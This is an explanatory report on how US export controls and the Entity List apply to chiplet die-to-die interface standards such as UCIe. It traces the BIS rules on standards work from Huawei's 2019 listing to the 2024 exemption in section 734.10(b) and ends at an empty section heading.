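# US export controls, restricted Chinese firms and chiplet interface standards

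## Chiplets, interface standards and the reach of US export rules

A chiplet is a die, or single piece of processed silicon, designed to be joined with others in one package so that they work as one chip. Chiplets from different companies fit together only if the companies have agreed on the link between them, which they do in industry consortia with both US and Chinese members. Some Chinese firms, including Huawei since 2019, are on a US government list that restricts what others may send them. The restriction covers information as well as goods, so it can apply to what an engineer says about wires and voltages in a meeting.

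### Why large processors come in pieces

For a long time designers made processors more powerful by shrinking the transistors and enlarging the die. Enlarging has a limit, because standard lithography machines print an area of about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, and cost becomes a problem well before that. Suppose that defects fall at random, on average one for every ten square centimetres of silicon, and that any defect ruins a die. The share of good dies is then e^(−A/10), where A is the area of one die in square centimetres. A die of 8 cm² comes out good about 45% of the time and a die of 2 cm² about 82% of the time. A maker who tests the small dies and joins only the good ones in fours gets the same total area and throws away much less silicon. (Makers also rescue flawed dies by switching off the damaged part, and packaging costs money, so the real saving is smaller.)

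The idea behind chiplets dates back to at least 1965, when Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, wrote that it might prove "more economical to build large systems out of smaller functions", in a passage headed "Day of reckoning" (Trader, 2022, *UCIe Consortium Incorporates, Nvidia and Alibaba Round Out Board*). Slides from the conference Future of Memory and Storage (2025) give other reasons for using chiplets. A company can assemble a product for one customer's needs from standard parts, and it can keep a circuit on the manufacturing process that suits it while moving the rest of the design to a newer one.

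AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, reach the size limit early because they need so much arithmetic and memory in one place. Synopsys' *Multi-Die SoCs Gaining Strength with Introduction of UCIe*, a bulletin from a maker of chip-design software, describes scaling up by joining the internal networks of several AI dies in one package. US officials worry that firms may also use packaging to get around controls on advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that firms may do so by grouping several chips made on older processes.

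### What a die-to-die interface has to fix

A die-to-die interface is the set of wires, signals and rules that two dies in one package use to exchange data. The main international standard for these interfaces is Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe). In its slides, the UCIe Consortium (2023), which runs the standard, divides the interface's work into layers.

The protocol layer defines what each message means, such as whether it is a request to read memory or a block of results. UCIe carries two protocols that the industry already used between separate chips, PCI Express (PCIe) and Compute Express Link (CXL). It also has a streaming option for designers' own protocols.

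The next layer down is a link layer, which UCIe calls the die-to-die adapter. It adds a checksum to the data so that the receiving die can detect errors and request the data again. It also negotiates the settings that both dies support, tracks whether the link is active or asleep, and divides the link between two protocols when both use it. A designer who wants to handle these tasks differently can bypass the adapter by using UCIe's raw mode.

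The physical layer turns the data into electrical signals. It sets speeds, voltages and clocking, and the number of parallel wires, or lanes, in a block. Early versions of UCIe allowed blocks of 16 or 64 lanes, and Electronic Design's *UCIe 3.0* describes a later 8-lane option for cheaper packages. In some configurations, the physical layer can move traffic from a broken lane to a spare.

The contact layout, or bump map, specifies where each tiny metal contact sits and what it carries. Two dies that agree on every protocol still cannot work together if their contacts do not line up, and software cannot fix the mismatch. The spacing depends on the packaging method. For dies stacked one on top of another, *Updates on UCIe Technology* (Das Sharma, 2024) gives a spacing of 10 micrometres or less.

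The interface also needs a start-up procedure, because two dies that have just received power do not yet have each other's parameters. In UCIe, the dies exchange these over a sideband, a channel separate from the main data lanes. They then "train" the main link, adjusting it until data arrives reliably.

An engineer can test a faulty circuit board by attaching instruments to the wires between chips, but cannot plug a logic analyser into the inside of a package, according to a white paper from the UCIe Consortium. Some chiplets also have no direct connection to the package's outer pins. UCIe 2.0 therefore added common functions for managing, testing and debugging every chiplet in a package. The latest version, UCIe 4.0, extends these functions and adds a standard connection to memory, according to the consortium.

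### How a consortium writes a standard

UCIe began as one company's document. Intel donated version 1.0, ten founding companies ratified it, and the consortium incorporated in June 2022. It has three tiers of members, which Trader sets out with their prices. Promoters make up the board. Contributors pay $10,000 a year and may join the working groups, the committees of engineers who do the drafting. Adopters pay $2,500 a year and see only the final specification. (Both fees double in the first year.)

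Separate groups draft the specification, divided roughly by technical area: electrical matters, protocol, form factor and compliance testing, manageability and security, and systems and software. A company that wants a change brings a proposal, often with measurements or a circuit to show that it will work, and engineers from rival firms critique it. Das Sharma (2023), in *SoC Construction Using UCIe*, lists access to intermediate specifications among the rights of Contributors, while Adopters wait for the numbered release. The drafts also include rejected ideas that the public never sees.

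Patents are the other reason to join. Companies that help write a standard often own patents on the methods in it, and a firm that builds to the standard may infringe them. Consortia deal with this by having members promise to license one another, but a firm that hasn't signed cannot count on those promises. The CXL Consortium, which manages one of the protocols that UCIe carries, offers even its Adopters protection on reasonable and non-discriminatory (RAND) terms. The MIPI Alliance, which writes interface standards for mobile devices, gives Adopters licences to develop products that comply. UCIe also offers its members intellectual-property protection under their agreements.

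A company can read a standard without having helped to write it and without a licence to use it. When the UCIe Consortium incorporated, it offered an evaluation copy of version 1.0 for download, but downloading it gave a company neither a seat in a working group nor patent protection. Expelling a firm from the working groups takes away its influence and its early view of the drafts, but it can still read whatever the consortium makes freely available. Ending its membership also takes away the patent promises, at least for future products, which could expose it to lawsuits in countries where the patents are in force.

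### What the export rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting commercial and dual-use (civilian and military) goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Part 734 of the rules, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, lists what is "subject to the EAR": everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items. A foreign-made item can be covered because it contains enough controlled US content (for China, usually more than 25% by value) or is the direct product of certain US technology or software.

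Whether an export subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, with the reasons for controlling each. Technology for making more advanced electronics falls under entry 3E001, which is controlled for reasons that include national security and missile technology, according to Base, a website that reproduces the list. Technology for more ordinary electronics falls under 3E991, and Base's *ECCN 3E991* gives anti-terrorism as the only reason for control. Items controlled only for that reason are known as AT-only and face the lightest control on the list. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are classed as EAR99. Companies can ordinarily send AT-only and EAR99 items to a civilian customer in China without a licence.

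The Entity List changes that for particular recipients. BIS first published it in 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons programmes, and has since widened it to organisations whose activities it judges contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Each entry has its own licence requirement. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, explain that some entries cover only certain items, while many cover everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. Licence applications usually face a presumption of denial. BIS confirmed in 2020 that Huawei's listing covers every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial.

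A branch of a firm on the Entity List is part of that firm, but a separately incorporated subsidiary is not on the list unless BIS names it. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but suspended it a few weeks later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, a consortium that checks its members against the Entity List has to look at the exact legal entity that signed the agreement.

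### When a remark is an export

The EAR cover technology as well as physical goods. BIS defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item (and for a few related activities, such as repair). It can take any form, including a drawing, a table of figures or a spoken sentence. Disclosing technology to a foreign person, even in conversation, is a "release". If the foreign person is in the United States, the release is a "deemed export". Sending technology abroad over a video call is an export, just as shipping goods is.

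BIS's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (August 2019) named non-public working groups, emails with attachments, closed document stores, presentations and draft position papers as ways a company might release technology to a listed firm without the required licence. BIS withdrew the opinion in June 2020, when it issued new rules for standards bodies, but the definitions of "technology" and "release" that the opinion relied on are still in force.

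Published information is outside the EAR. The rules define "published" as available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Information that is sold can still qualify if anyone who wants it can buy it, but information shared under a duty of confidence does not, which is a problem for consortium drafts. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* explains that engineers exchange technology well before the final text of a standard appears, and that some of it never gets into that text.

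Suppose an engineer at a US company joins a video call where a working group is trying to settle a voltage limit, and she explains how her company's unpublished receiver circuit handles a weak signal. One of the twenty people listening is a Chinese engineer in Shenzhen whose employer has an Entity List entry covering all items subject to the EAR.

Her explanation would help someone develop a receiver, so it is technology. Because it is of US origin and unpublished, it is subject to the EAR. Saying it aloud to people abroad releases it. If it is only EAR99, she would ordinarily need no licence for the other nineteen listeners, even if several of them worked for unlisted Chinese firms. But BIS treats a listed firm's employees as subject to the same licensing requirements as the firm, so her company could need a licence to release it to the man in Shenzhen, and BIS would probably refuse. Without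 an exemption, his presence would therefore restrict what she may say to everyone on the call. Since July 2024, a standards exemption has taken some releases of this kind outside the rules.

The rules restrict what she discloses. BIS does not forbid dealings with a listed firm as such, though it calls them a red flag, and she exports nothing by listening to the man in Shenzhen. Not every technical statement counts as "technology" under the EAR, either. In a 2023 opinion on data that a company wanted to share with the International Civil Aviation Organization, BIS accepted that information falls outside the EAR if it is not necessary for developing, producing or using an item on the Commerce Control List, or if it only describes how a product performs and the company intends to share it with competitors. By that reasoning, she could probably report how fast her receiver runs. The same reasoning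 may not cover an explanation of how it reaches that speed, which a colleague in the working group is likely to ask for next.

One way to avoid the problem would be to write separate standards. Chinese and other chiplets would then have incompatible die-to-die interfaces and could not connect directly. This might make it harder for a listed firm to build foreign chiplets into its processors, but it might also push China to produce every part itself and leave outsiders knowing less about how its chips work. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar debate over the chip controls themselves. Some companies and analysts say the controls encourage Chinese self-reliance, although that was already a goal of Chinese policy.

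## Huawei's 2019 listing and the first rules on standards meetings

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Huawei was then taking part in hundreds of standards bodies, according to Gesmer Updegrove (2022), a Boston law firm that advises such bodies. Each body had to work out within days whether its ordinary meetings now involved illegal exports. IEEE, the international engineers' association, reminded its members that violations could bring large fines or prison.

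### What the standards bodies did

The EAR has an important exclusion for published information, which includes information released at a meeting generally accessible to the interested public. IEEE's standards arm, which writes the technical standards behind Wi-Fi, runs such meetings. *Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity or Individual* (Muirhead, 2019), an email sent on 19 May, shows that it had ground rules in circulation by that date.

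The 23 May version of the IEEE Standards Association's *Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity or Individual* (2019) allowed Huawei to keep taking part in standards meetings. Anyone who paid the fee could attend, and the association intended to publish its drafts openly, so a listed firm's engineers could still make proposals and vote. Other participants could debate those proposals with them in public sessions. The association gave no assurance about private conversations outside the sessions and told participants to ask their own lawyers about those.

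The rules caused more difficulty for IEEE's journals, because manuscripts under review are not yet published. On 22 May, IEEE (2019) barred listed firms' staff from seeing other people's submissions before acceptance, which in practice stopped them from acting as peer reviewers. It also said they could not order an IEEE coffee mug from the United States. Chinese scientists protested strongly, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* (2019). IEEE asked the US government to clarify the rules and lifted the ban on 2 June. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) explained that IEEE had acted quickly to protect volunteers from legal risk. The replacement guidance from IEEE (2019) allowed employees to order a mug if it was sent to their home.

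Consortia that draft standards in private could not rely on open meetings in the same way. The Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies Wi-Fi products, announced by 24 May that it had "temporarily restricted" Huawei's part in activities covered by the US order, without revoking its membership. It did not name the activities or explain its legal reasoning. Five days later Huawei was back on the Alliance's public member list, again without explanation, according to Android Authority's *HUAWEI pushed out of Wi-Fi Alliance* (2019).

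Reports conflict on whether the SD Association, which sets memory card standards, expelled Huawei. TechNode's *Huawei shrugs off impact of losing access to standards setters* (2019) said that it had. On 29 May, Hou and Li's *Memory Card Industry Group Denies Suspending Huawei’s Membership* (2019) reported that the association denied suspending Huawei but admitted limiting its power within the group. Huawei's name had returned to the member list by then. In Android Authority's *HUAWEI was reinstated in the SD Association* (2019), a Huawei representative said the association had only modified the company's membership temporarily.

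On 17 May, Huawei told JEDEC, which sets standards for semiconductors, that it was voluntarily suspending its membership because of the restrictions. JEDEC's website still named Huawei's representative as a director, according to iPhone in Canada's *Wi-Fi Alliance, SD Association Limit Huawei’s Access to Future Standards* (2019). By 30 May, Huawei was on the member lists of JEDEC, the SD Association, the Wi-Fi Alliance and the body that runs the USB standard, according to Cheng and Ma's *Global standard setting bodies repose faith in Huawei* (2019), an article in the state-owned China Daily.

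BIS had not changed the rules in the week when Huawei's name returned to the member lists, and its later history of the episode mentions nothing about standards between 22 May and August. The SD Association was still describing a reduced role for Huawei on the day the company's name reappeared on its list. The member lists are therefore weak evidence of what Huawei's engineers could see or hear.

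A listed firm could lawfully belong to a standards group while being excluded from its technical work, and some lawyers recommended roughly that. Gesmer Updegrove's *Export Restrictions, Membership Organizations and Huawei* (2019), a client note from that May, advised that a listed firm could stay a member as long as it received nothing that needed a licence. That ruled out members-only technical meetings and drafts, even if the group intended to publish the result. US participants could listen to Huawei's engineers but should not answer their technical questions. This is an odd arrangement for a standards committee, since it prevents US participants from making their own technical case to Huawei.

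### The 5G licence of May 2019

BIS first dealt with standards in its *Temporary General License* (2019), published on 22 May and valid for 90 days from 20 May. The licence restored the rules that applied before the listing, but only for Huawei and its 68 listed affiliates, and for four purposes. Three concerned existing networks, existing handsets and security flaws. The fourth was work "necessary for the development of 5G standards" in a duly recognised international body. BIS gave eight examples of such bodies, including IEEE, the International Telecommunication Union and 3GPP, the partnership that writes standards for mobile networks.

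An engineer working on 5G could therefore tell Huawei's staff anything she could have told them without a licence on 15 May. Before she did, her company had to certify in writing that the disclosure qualified, and it had to keep the certification on file.

The licence covered only 5G. BIS may have thought that other standards work had never needed permission, or the listing may have restricted all non-public standards work, with BIS choosing to exempt only 5G. Gesmer Updegrove raised both possibilities but could not say which was right. Committees writing standards for memory cards or for the links between dies therefore had no guidance on whether they needed permission.

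In August BIS extended the licence but removed the 5G clause, saying that existing provisions of the EAR were enough. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates standards work in the United States, had written to BIS about those provisions in June. The change generally matched ANSI's position, according to its *Commerce Department Extends Waiver to US Companies for Limited Business with Huawei* (2019).

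Alongside that change, BIS listed another 46 Huawei affiliates and posted the advisory opinion in which it named closed working groups as one place where a company might break the rules. Companies learned that they did not need the 5G permission, but that much of what they did in standards meetings required a licence.

The opinion was unclear about drafts. BIS prohibited sharing drafts and position papers that disclosed controlled technology "without the intent of it being made publicly available", for example in a final standard. This could be read as allowing drafts intended for publication, but the prohibition on closed working groups in the same list had no such exception, and most consortium drafts circulate in those groups. *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020), an alert from the law firm Wiley, noted that engineers also routinely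 exchange preparatory material that nobody intends to publish, and that the ban on sharing drafts might well cover it.

### The June 2020 rule

This uncertainty lasted ten months, until BIS's *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) rewrote the licence requirement for Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates on 18 June 2020. A company could now release EAR99 or AT-only technology to them without a licence if it did so among members of a "standards organization" to develop or revise a "standard". BIS withdrew the advisory opinion the same day.

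BIS said it was worried about US influence, because Huawei was still taking part in many important standards bodies and BIS wanted them to give US proposals full consideration. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage* (2020) described the rule as a return to the "status quo ante" for standards work, though not for commercial dealings. Unlike the 2019 licence, the rule was not limited to 5G.

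The rule applied only to Huawei, however. BIS received 22 comments on it, and eight pointed out that other firms on the Entity List also sat in standards bodies. A US engineer could now explain a circuit to Huawei without a licence, but could need one to give the same explanation to another listed firm at the same meeting. The rule also left out software, although engineers often share code to show how a proposed feature would behave.

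The definition of a "standards organization" also caused problems. BIS took it from OMB Circular A-119, which guides federal agencies in using privately written standards. The circular describes a body with features such as openness, consensus and an appeals process. Many traditional standards organisations fit that description, but industry consortia may not. Four commenters asked BIS to confirm that consortia counted, and one asked it not to exclude bodies with paid membership.

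The question mattered for chiplets because the 2020 rule was still in force when the UCIe Consortium, which has fee-paying members, incorporated in June 2022. For about the consortium's first three months, any US member that wanted to rely on the rule would have had to decide whether the consortium was the kind of organisation it covered.

### The September 2022 rule

BIS removed that problem on 9 September 2022 by dropping the definition. The new rule (BIS 2022) covered "standards-related activity", regardless of the kind of body in which it took place. This meant developing, adopting or applying a standard with the intention of publishing the result. It included conformity assessment, which is the testing and certification of products against a standard.

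The rule added EAR99 and AT-only software to the technology that BIS had already allowed. It also added some more strictly controlled software and technology for encrypting and decrypting data, of a kind used in ordinary products such as phones and printers. BIS had accepted that a standard written without proper attention to encryption could become a security problem. It did not extend the permission to cryptanalysis (code-breaking).

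BIS said the new rule applied to every firm on the Entity List, and the first reactions were favorable. Gesmer Updegrove told clients that the rule gave commenters virtually everything they had asked for. NIST's *Commerce Levels Playing Field to Support U.S. Stakeholder Participation in International Standards* (2022) quotes a senior Commerce official as saying it would ensure that US companies "fully participate and lead in standards development".

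The engineer in the earlier example wants to explain her company's unpublished receiver circuit on a video call while a listed firm's employee listens in Shenzhen. Under the 2019 licence, she would have needed a specific licence because a chiplet link is not a 5G standard. Under the 2020 rule, she could have explained it without one only if the listener's employer was Huawei or one of its listed affiliates and the consortium met the rule's definition. BIS seemed to remove both conditions in September 2022, but she still had to know that the technology was EAR99 or AT-only, since more tightly controlled technology was not exempt. She also had to limit the discussion to the standard. BIS warned that a one-to-one conversation outside the standards activity would still need a licence.

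Some of the remaining gaps came from the rule's wording. The rule covered only standards "with which compliance is not mandatory", although governments sometimes make a voluntary standard compulsory later, as happens with international aircraft standards. Commenters were also unsure whether the rule protected work on a standard after its release, when most conformance testing takes place. Gesmer Updegrove asked whether a standard available only to an organisation's members counted as published, which would determine whether the rule covered a consortium that sells its final text to members.

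The larger gap came from how BIS lists firms. Each entry on the Entity List cites the sections of the EAR on which its licence requirement is based. Most cite section 744.11, the general provision for organisations that act against US national security or foreign policy interests, but BIS can also cite separate controls on particular end uses and end users, such as military and military-intelligence ones. The 2022 rule lifted only the requirement under section 744.11. Requirements under other sections still applied, whether the firm's entry cited those sections or they covered the firm for some other reason. *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies Involved in Standard-Related Activities* (2022), another alert from Wiley, warned clients about this within days.

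The rule applied to all listed firms in principle, but for many it removed only part of the restriction. BIS (2024) described the scope more narrowly than it had in 2022, saying that the permission had applied to firms whose licence requirement referred solely to section 744.11. BIS was making greater use of the controls that the rule did not lift. It reported that between June 2020 and July 2024, over 400 entities joined the list with a requirement that cited some other provision, though this count probably includes firms listed after the 2022 rule took effect.

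The engineer's company therefore had to check not only whether a listed firm was on the video call, but also which sections the firm's entry cited and whether any other end-use control applied. The company might not even know who was present. In some international bodies, one commenter had told BIS in 2020, participants declare their country but not their employer. Those who do name an employer may not do so before the meeting starts. Another commenter expected its legal department to forbid attendance at any meeting where a listed firm might turn up. Such a ban would have serious drawbacks, but a cautious lawyer would have reason to adopt it.

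### Did US firms withdraw or fall silent?

In a 2022 rule, BIS wrote that uncertainty had caused US companies to limit their participation in standards work. In a 2024 rule, it said that companies had "stopped sharing information and data" in international standards bodies, partly because listed firms other than Huawei were there. It added that standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a less than ideal place to hold meetings. BIS did not name a company that withdrew or give figures for attendance or technical contributions in either rule.

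BIS relied heavily on public comments and on conversations with industry. Of the 22 comments on the 2020 rule, 17 raised concerns about reduced US participation and leadership. Some described current effects, including one that reported US companies had reservations about taking part fully. Others warned of possible effects, for instance that not knowing who employed the other participants "could stifle" US participation. Six of the nine relevant comments submitted after the 2022 rule expressed concern that the controls were still an obstacle.

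Almost all the comments on the 2020 rule came from trade associations, standards organisations and other industry groups, and most wanted BIS to widen the permission. They had a motive to stress the harm, although they were also best placed to see it. The law firms were a little more measured. Wiley wrote that the uncertainty had chilled US participation "in some cases", and Gesmer Updegrove recalled that some clients had adopted new procedures they would not otherwise have wanted.

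Most US firms probably stayed in standards organisations after Huawei's 2019 listing, though some of them probably said less, since the rules restricted speaking but not listening. The best-known restrictions on Huawei's membership were lifted or eased within two weeks, and a year later BIS described Huawei and US companies as working in many of the same organisations.

If so, attendance records would miss most of the effect. A better test would count the technical proposals that US firms submitted before and after May 2019, and compare working groups that had listed members with groups that had none. Comparing groups matters because the pandemic moved many meetings online in 2020, which would have changed participation anyway. The 2022 and 2024 rules, and the comments that BIS summarised in them, contain no such count. They make it plausible that the controls discouraged US engineers from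 speaking, but do not show by how much.

Several comments also predicted that shutting out listed firms would encourage Chinese organisations to write their own standards and use the size of the Chinese market to spread them. One pointed out that a firm shut out of a standards body may not have promised to license its patents, which leaves it free to use them against everyone who builds to the standard. Another commenter worried that listed firms would keep quiet about security flaws they found. BIS agreed that competing national standards would be bad for US interests, but again did not try to measure how likely they were.

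BIS did not wait for better data. In July 2024, it conceded that the 2022 permission had been too narrow and judged that the risk of losing US influence over standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology to listed firms. It then removed qualifying releases for standards work from the EAR, regardless of which section a firm's entry cited.

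## The July 2024 exemption for standards work

The standards exemption, section 734.10(b) of the EAR, took effect on 18 July 2024. It allows the engineer in the earlier example to explain her receiver circuit to the listed firm's employee without a licence if she does so for work on a standard, the technology is lightly controlled, and the standard is already public or meant for publication. For chiplets, the condition on technology is the most difficult, because the Commerce Control List places light controls on ordinary circuits and strict controls on some advanced ones.

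### What the exemption covers

The official text of the section, BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity*, defines a standard as "any document or other writing" that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or production methods, for common and repeated use. The definition applies regardless of who writes the document, so a standard from a consortium of fee-paying companies qualifies just as one from a United Nations agency does, which was not clear under the 2020 rule.

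Standards-related activities include developing, adopting or applying a standard. BIS lists their purposes, which include drafting, revising, interpreting, implementing and maintaining a standard, and it also counts conformity assessment. "Implementing" extends the exemption furthest, because a company implements a die-to-die standard when it designs a chiplet that follows it, perhaps years after the working group has finished. An organisation such as a certification authority can also carry out a standards-related activity without belonging to the body that published the standard, as BIS (2024) confirmed in the notice that introduced the exemption.

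BIS did not exempt everything that happens in a standards body. Commenters had asked it to cover general exchanges about industry trends and emerging issues, but BIS left the definition unchanged on that point, saying that the relevant activities of such bodies were either already covered or outside the EAR. So an engineer who discusses her company's next manufacturing process over dinner is not protected just because the dinner follows a working group meeting.

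The exemption covers technology and software, but not goods. The technology or software must be EAR99, AT-only, or on BIS's short list of more tightly controlled items. That list includes certain software and technology for cryptographic functions, which could matter to a chiplet standard with encrypted links between dies. In October 2024 BIS added some spacecraft software and technology to the list, which are not relevant to chiplet standards.

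The last condition is that the standard is already published, or that the activity occurs with the intent that the resulting standard will be published. BIS applies the intent requirement to the standard, not to each contribution, so a rejected proposal or a measurement left out of the final text can qualify. The 2019 advisory opinion had left companies unsure about such preparatory material. The Linux Foundation suggests that groups document their intent, for example in meeting minutes. This is sensible for a project that might collapse, because its members would have no published standard as evidence.

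### Why leaving the EAR does more than waiving a licence

The 2022 rule waived only the licence requirement under section 744.11. Under the 2024 exemption, technology that a company releases for standards work is not subject to the EAR. BIS explains at the start of its rules on scope that a person has no obligations under the EAR if neither their item nor their activity is subject to them.

BIS's other controls on end uses and end users therefore no longer apply to standards work either. *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists controls on military users, chip manufacturing and advanced computing among them. The change also eases restrictions on whole countries. One commenter had told BIS that the restrictions on Russia and Belarus, which extend to some EAR99 and AT-only items, affected standards work even more than the Entity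 List did. BIS answered with the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), where the US and Russian aviation authorities both take part.

Under the exemption, a company also no longer has to know who is listening, and instead examines what its engineer wants to say. Commenters had complained that they needed to "over screen" participants and keep repeating the checks in case BIS restricted someone new. Their concern was reasonable, as BIS added 143 organisations to the Entity List in 2025, going by the figures in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The exemption suits large working groups because a company can find out about its own circuits but often can't find out who strangers work for. However, someone has to classify the technology before the engineer speaks, and few engineers know the control list.

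The exemption covers only releases made for standards work. If a company shares a drawing with a restricted firm for that purpose and then sends the firm the same drawing to win a supply contract, the second release needs its own justification. Treasury Department sanctions and the rules on military technology still apply because they are based on other laws.

Some limits in section 744.6 of the EAR also survive. That section restricts the support that "US persons", such as citizens, permanent residents and US companies, may give to certain activities abroad, including weapons programmes, military intelligence and chipmaking in China. The chipmaking limits, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, extend to items "not subject to the EAR", so moving technology outside the EAR does not lift them. They cover items for Chinese companies' chip factories,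 and certain manufacturing equipment with its software and technology, and are strictest for factories making advanced chips. BIS counts a logic chip as advanced if it has non-planar transistors or is made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or less, which includes most current processors.

Wiley's alert calls the exemption a "bright-line exception" that removes the need for BIS's permission under part 744. That description is fair for controls that apply only to items subject to the EAR, but too simple for section 744.6, which is also in part 744.

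### BIS's case for the exemption

BIS justified the exemption by arguing that if US companies are absent or quiet, foreign companies can write standards alone and set "indigenous benchmarks" that suit themselves. US companies would then have to change their products and manufacturing to match, or lose sales. BIS also treats this as a security problem. It cites the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, the law behind its powers, which ties national security to US technological leadership and to US companies' ability to compete in world markets.

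The argument is plausible, but BIS named no standard that a foreign rival had won because US engineers kept quiet. Its fullest example, ICAO, concerns air safety, where nearly everyone benefits from a single set of rules. Chips are a harder case because other parts of the EAR aim to keep Chinese AI chips behind American ones, and a good common standard for joining dies would help a listed firm as well as its US competitors. When BIS weighed US influence over standards against leakage of technology, it did not consider what a listed firm gains from the finished standard, perhaps because the firm could read a published standard whether or not it had helped to write it.

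### Paid membership and private test events

The exemption depends on the word "published", and many consortia do not publish in the ordinary sense. One consortium told BIS that it gives its standards to anyone who signs its membership agreement and pays its dues, and it feared that this would not count as publication. BIS replied that a standard can count as published even if access requires paid membership, as long as any interested member of the public can pay the dues and join.

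This helps consortia that sell membership to anyone, but it is less helpful to those that require members to keep the final text confidential. A commenter had asked BIS to accept membership bodies "apart from confidentiality responsibilities", but BIS addressed only the fee in its answer. A confidentiality requirement still keeps a text from counting as published.

BIS was no clearer about copyright. Another commenter pointed out that almost every standard carries a copyright notice, many forbid copying, and some organisations defend their copyrights in court. BIS replied that the new exemption made it unnecessary to change the definition, but this is circular because the exemption uses the same definition. BIS presumably does not think an ordinary copyright notice stops a standard from being published, since it accepts books and subscriptions, but it did not say so. The difficulty is smaller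 for UCIe, which has offered the public evaluation copies of its specification, than for a body that shows its text only to members.

The comment on private testing matters more for chiplets. Computer and communications standards often leave enough detail open that two products can both comply and still fail to work together. Companies resolve these failures at events called plugfests, where they connect their products and look for the causes. The sessions are confidential because the products may be unannounced, and two competitors may exchange technical details that nobody else at the event sees. The commenter asked BIS to cover such events explicitly.

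BIS replied that it agreed with "most of" the comments in that group, without mentioning plugfests, and clarified that the exemption covers work on a standard that is already published. The Linux Foundation concludes that BIS appears to have endorsed the commenters' view. That is probably right, because testing for compatibility is a normal part of implementing a standard, and BIS requires only the standard to be public, not the meeting. Still, a company that follows this reading is relying on a general answer to a group of comments.

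### Too narrow or too loose?

The first reactions came mostly from organisations that wanted the exemption. Boeing, the Aerospace Industries Association, the Wi-Fi Alliance and the standards body UL Standards & Engagement welcomed it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Align Standards-Setting Rules With Fundamental Research Controls*. The Technology Trade Regulation Alliance, a trade group, also welcomed it but wanted BIS to go much further.

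The Alliance objected to the condition on permitted items. The EAR also exclude published information, fundamental research and patents, and a company does not have to classify the technology first in any of those cases. The Alliance argued that sharing information in public standards work is another form of publication, which BIS should not restrict whatever the technology's classification. It doubted that BIS had a clear legal basis for the restriction and called it inconsistent with BIS's treatment of other commercial speech protected by the First Amendment. If BIS would not exempt all technology, the Alliance wanted it to look for more control-list entries to exempt, especially in the categories for electronics, computers and telecommunications.

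The present rules have an odd result. A company may post an unclassified but tightly controlled circuit design on a public website, and the design is then published and outside the EAR. If the company instead describes the circuit only to 20 engineers who are writing a public standard, it may need a licence. One defence of this distinction is that a company rarely publishes its best design, because that gives it to every competitor, but might be more willing to reveal it in a closed meeting, where it can hope to win a vote in return. This argument is weaker for meetings that anyone can pay to attend.

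None of the commenters quoted in Export Compliance Daily worried about leakage, which is unsurprising given who they were. But the exemption lets engineers from firms such as Huawei question some of the best interface designers in the United States. Section 734.10(b) doesn't require a company to certify in writing that a disclosure qualifies, as the 2019 licence for 5G work did, so BIS may never hear about a release that exceeded the exemption.

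However, even before the exemption, a listed firm had a possible route to the information through unlisted Chinese companies in the same working group, which can ordinarily receive it without a licence. It would be illegal for them to pass US technology on to a listed firm without permission, but BIS would have difficulty catching them. The exemption therefore probably adds little to what a listed firm can learn about a draft under discussion. It could add more in private sessions, where an engineer has time to go into detail and nobody else would notice if she strayed from the standard.

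### Classifying chip technology

Suppose the engineer's working group is writing the next version of a die-to-die standard, which its consortium intends to publish, and one member is a firm whose Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR. Whether she can answer the firm's questions depends largely on how her company classifies her answers.

A company classifies technology mainly by the product it is for. Technology for the AI accelerators in entry 3A090 falls under entry 3E001, which is too tightly controlled for the exemption, but only if it is "required" for the product. In the EAR, "required" technology is the portion specifically responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. Much of the rest falls under 3E991, which is AT-only, or is EAR99.

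BIS's first controls on AI accelerators, in October 2022, used both processing performance and the speed at which data moves in and out of the chip. BIS dropped the data-speed test a year later. If it had kept that test, the case for treating technology for a fast die-to-die interface as "required" for a controlled chip would have been much stronger. A cautious lawyer might still argue that some interface technology belongs in 3E001, because some processors reach the performance threshold only when an interface joins several dies that would each fall below it alone. The argument seems weaker for a general-purpose link that is also used in laptops and network switches, but a company would want legal advice before relying on that.

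### A draft contact layout

The engineer circulates a drawing that shows where each metal contact should sit and what signal it should carry. The drawing is technology because it helps someone develop a chiplet. It is likely to be AT-only or EAR99, because the contact positions are common to every product that follows the standard, including many that BIS barely controls. The group plans to publish the standard it is developing, so all the conditions are met and she needs no licence.

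The release still qualifies if the group chooses another company's layout over hers, but it would not if the consortium planned to keep the final layout confidential among its members. The limits on US persons are unlikely to matter here, because a map of contacts is little help in running a chip factory.

In the drawing's notes, the engineer might describe how her company's supplier bonds the two dies, to show that the contacts can sit closer together. The notes would then contain manufacturing technology, and her company would have to classify them separately from the drawing.

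### Leading-edge detail to support a proposal

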